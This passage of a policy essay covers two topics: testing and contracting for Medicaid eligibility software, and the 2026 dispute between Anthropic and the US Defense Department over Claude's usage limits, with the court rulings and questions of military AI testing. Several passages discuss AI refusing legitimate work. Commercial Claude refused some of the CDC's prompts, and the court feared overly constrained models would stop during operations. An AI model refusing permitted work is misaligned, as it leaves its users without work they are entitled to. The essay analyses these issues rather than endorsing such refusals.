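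| Shared team, nearly all harm on claimants | $15,000 | $605,000 | $20,000 | No | Yes |

In the last row, 20 agencies would turn down a test that costs $400,000 and prevents $12.4 million of harm. Real agencies care about the people they serve, and some would pay anyway. But a wrongful denial can save public money. Wisconsin estimates that about 63,000 adults could lose coverage under the work rules, which would reduce Medicaid spending by $532.6 million a year, or about $8,450 per person. The saving is the same if the person was entitled to coverage. Compensating wrongly treated claimants would change the calculation by making their loss a cost to the agency. A federal grant for a shared team, or a rule requiring one, would remove the need for each agency to profit.

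As with shared laboratories for hospitals, some local work would remain. Suppose $84,000 of the $120,000 saving in the first example comes from finding faults in the common software, and $36,000 from finding faults that only one agency has, such as a broken link to its own wage records. The shared team would find the faults in the common software. To find its own faults, the agency might pay $25,000 a year for part of an analyst's time and a regular check of randomly chosen cases. It would gain $64,000 from the shared tests and another $11,000 from the local ones.

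States have tried sharing technology, with results that MACPAC calls mixed. It reports that 13 states worked together on systems to pay health providers for adopting electronic records, and that a few now reuse technology from Virginia. But CMS gave up on a shared tool for screening providers because states did not adopt it.

### Contract terms that keep knowledge with the buyer

Ownership of the software is a sensible contract term, but Michigan's 2010 audit shows that it isn't enough. The buyer also needs current documentation, its data in a form that another company can use, and a plain-language list of the rules or prompts behind each decision. It should own the test cases and their correct answers, including those the vendor's engineers helped to write. To protect itself, the buyer can withhold the final payment until its own staff have installed an update and traced a planted fault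 without help.

The contract should define a defect, for example as any output that conflicts with the agreed specification or with the law in force when the vendor delivered the system. The vendor would repair defects free of charge by a set deadline and correct the cases they had affected, which would have covered the second half of Georgia's problem. An outside expert could settle disputes. Colorado's contract with Deloitte now has procedures for problems the company caused, after a former employee complained that the state was paying Deloitte to fix them.

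*Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that Wyden and two other Democratic senators asked CMS in October 2026 to set tougher standards for Medicaid contractors. According to EconoTimes, the senators want regular reports on errors, independent audits, public access to contracts and performance records, free repairs, and financial penalties when a system failure wrongly ends someone's coverage. The error reports would be more useful if vendors also had to disclose faults they had found in similar systems elsewhere. Penalties need more care. MACPAC warns that they may reduce the number of companies willing to bid, and a vendor facing a large penalty has a stronger reason to blame the state's instructions.

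A buyer of AI needs the right to test the product, publish what it finds and let outside experts do both. It should get notice before the model changes and be able to keep the old version running while it tests the new one. The contract can also set the price of the vendor's help if the buyer later switches to another vendor, since the buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs.

The buyer needs someone on its side who can use these terms. MACPAC advises that state employees, not vendors, should make the technical and policy decisions and be able to judge the quality of a contractor's work. A state could begin with two or three people who read the error reports, check a monthly sample of cases and question the estimates. At Kentucky's price of about $150 an hour, an analyst who showed that a 28,000-hour job needed only 26,000 hours would save the state about $300,000.

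## The US military and Anthropic: who judges whether a model is reliable enough

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, refused to let the US military use it for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. One of its reasons was that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the Medicaid disputes, states complained that their contractors kept too much of their knowledge to themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, told the department what it thought Claude could not do, and the department refused to be bound by that judgment.

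### What Anthropic asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the US defence department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

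Anthropic had a different main reason for each, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law still allows it. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, may prove critical for national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. But he said today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

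In private emails, Amodei also described reliability as a problem for surveillance, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in its own operations. His public statement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far Claude falls short of the necessary reliability.

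### What the Pentagon objected to

Pete Hegseth, the secretary, had ordered in January that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. In a post on X three days later, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He objected to a company ruling out any lawful use, whatever its reasons.

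The department also feared that Anthropic would interfere during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. That would be a serious defect in a military system, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company's executives to approve an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

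Michael's other example was a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify the operation as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

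Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) says Anthropic had also built the two limits into its models, but the California court described them as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

Built-in safeguards can still obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The military had its own version with fewer restrictions, but a buyer that had read about the CDC's experience could reasonably want to know what else a model might refuse.

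### The designation in court

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and that day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws that each allow the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified this. He warned that the department would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

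On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the first law. That law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term does not amount to either. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin stressed that the department remained free to buy from another supplier.

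The second law, from 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. On 25 September that court ruled two to one for the department. As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive if it can "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing what the buyer needs. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

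The majority also took seriously the risk that overly constrained models would shut down and cause operations to fail, which Judge Gregory Katsas called a "deeply sobering prospect" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

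Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which appears alongside words such as "sabotage", as covering only deceptive acts, so an honest refusal would not count. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three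 cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

### Whether testing answers the court's worry

The majority is right that a vendor influences every new version of its model, but this is true of all AI vendors. Buyers usually protect themselves by testing each version before relying on it, and the department already does this with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. It can only supply a replacement. Before the military uses the replacement, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and evaluations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

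Testing addresses the department's fear that Anthropic will make Claude too restrictive better than it addresses the fear of deliberate sabotage. Suppose the department runs 500 realistic prompts through each new version. If the version refuses 2% of legitimate requests, the testers should see about ten refusals, and they can keep the old version while they complain. But the same test would have a 99.5% chance of missing a hidden fault that appears in one request in 100,000. Lin found nothing in the department's record that discussed its ability to test new versions or explained why this was not enough.

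She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The department's regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that after reorganisations in 2025 his office had taken over AI risk assessments because of its expertise. His office may well have that expertise, but he was also negotiating the contract, and bank regulators would not have accepted a model review from someone with such a stake in the outcome.

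### What the department can judge for itself

Testing whether a chatbot answers questions well is much easier than testing whether a weapon can safely choose its own targets. The department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the hardware and software rigorously, under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, and test again after significant changes. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

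Suppose the department would accept a weapon only if it mistakes a civilian for a target in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The department would need about 3,000 trials without any such mistake to be 95% confident that the weapon met this standard (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The trials would also have to resemble the war in which the weapon is used, because tests in clear desert air would be weak evidence of how it performs in a smoky city.

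The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is best placed to insist on such trials. Congress created it in 1983 to judge independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the director's staff approve the plans and report on the results. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

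In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly halving its size. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

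The services still have their own testers after the cut, so the department can still find out a good deal about its weapons. But it lost people whose job was to question the testers' work and who had no programme of their own to defend. Some of their work may have duplicated what others did, as Hegseth said. AI makes the job larger, though, because a new version of a model can arrive every few months and each needs a new review.

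The department also has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, formed in 2022, which spreads AI through the military and develops ways to test it. In July 2025 the office signed the agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. The following month the department placed the office under Michael. Its staff may know more about language models than anyone else in the Pentagon, but its main purpose is to get AI into use, and Michael is in charge of that effort.

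It is hard to say how many people in the department could evaluate a model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the department had not defined its AI workforce or identified everyone in it, so it could not properly assess what skills it had or forecast what it would need. The office recommended that the department make somebody responsible for defining and identifying that workforce. The finding is three years old and covers everyone who works with AI, so it doesn't show that the department lacks good evaluators.

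Civilian agencies follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Both exempt national security systems. Under M-25-21, agencies must meet extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. They must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and arrange human oversight suited to the risk. Agencies can waive these safeguards in some cases. Under M-25-22, agencies are to involve experts from several fields in a purchase, write contracts that let them keep testing the product, and guard against dependence on a single vendor. Neither memorandum specifies how much an overseer must know.

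### Reliability and permission

Only one of Anthropic's two limits depends on how reliable Claude is. Enough realistic testing could establish whether Claude can tell a soldier from a civilian, at least in the conditions tested. The other limit concerns whether the government should be allowed to use AI to assemble a detailed picture of every American's life, and an error-free surveillance system would, if anything, worry Amodei more.

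A vendor may know things about a model's reliability that the buyer does not. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in ways that no single customer would. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why this gap in knowledge matters more for autonomous weapons than for other military AI. Suppose a system flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a person reviews the video before anyone acts, they can catch the error before it does harm. If the system is inside a weapon that fires by itself, perhaps out of radio range, nobody may be able to stop it. Users who don't know what mistakes to expect can't restrict the weapon to situations where it is safe.

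Wood and Rebera think soldiers with good judgment can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand, as long as they know a necessary minimum about how the systems work. They are not arguing for a vendor's veto, and their view partly supports the department, whose officers are trained to make such judgments and know the battlefield much better than Anthropic does. But somebody has to supply that minimum knowledge, and for a new model the vendor is often the first to have it.

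The department should still not treat a vendor's warning as final. Anthropic may be too cautious, perhaps to protect its reputation, just as other vendors play down faults to keep a contract. The department could test the claim by running the trials itself or by accepting the offer of joint research. Whatever the tests show, officials who answer to the public should decide whether one wrongly identified civilian in 1,000 is acceptable, based on how often soldiers make the same mistake and what would happen without the weapon.

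The argument against the vendor is stronger when the question is which uses to permit. Voters did not choose Amodei, and another company could use the same power to block an operation that Congress had authorised. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Amodei himself accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

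The government's authority doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose. Anthropic stated its limits in advance and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could simply decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have left both the company's refusal and the government's authority intact. It works less well if every capable vendor refuses, or if contractors have already built Claude into their own products, which was one of the department's concerns.

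The designation could also leave the department knowing less about its vendors' models. Under the appeals court's ruling, a vendor can still say that its model is unreliable, because the majority treated the refused contract term as the reason for the exclusion. But a company that has watched this dispute may decide it is safer not to. The department would then have to find the model's weaknesses itself, with half as many people in the office that independently checks its tests.
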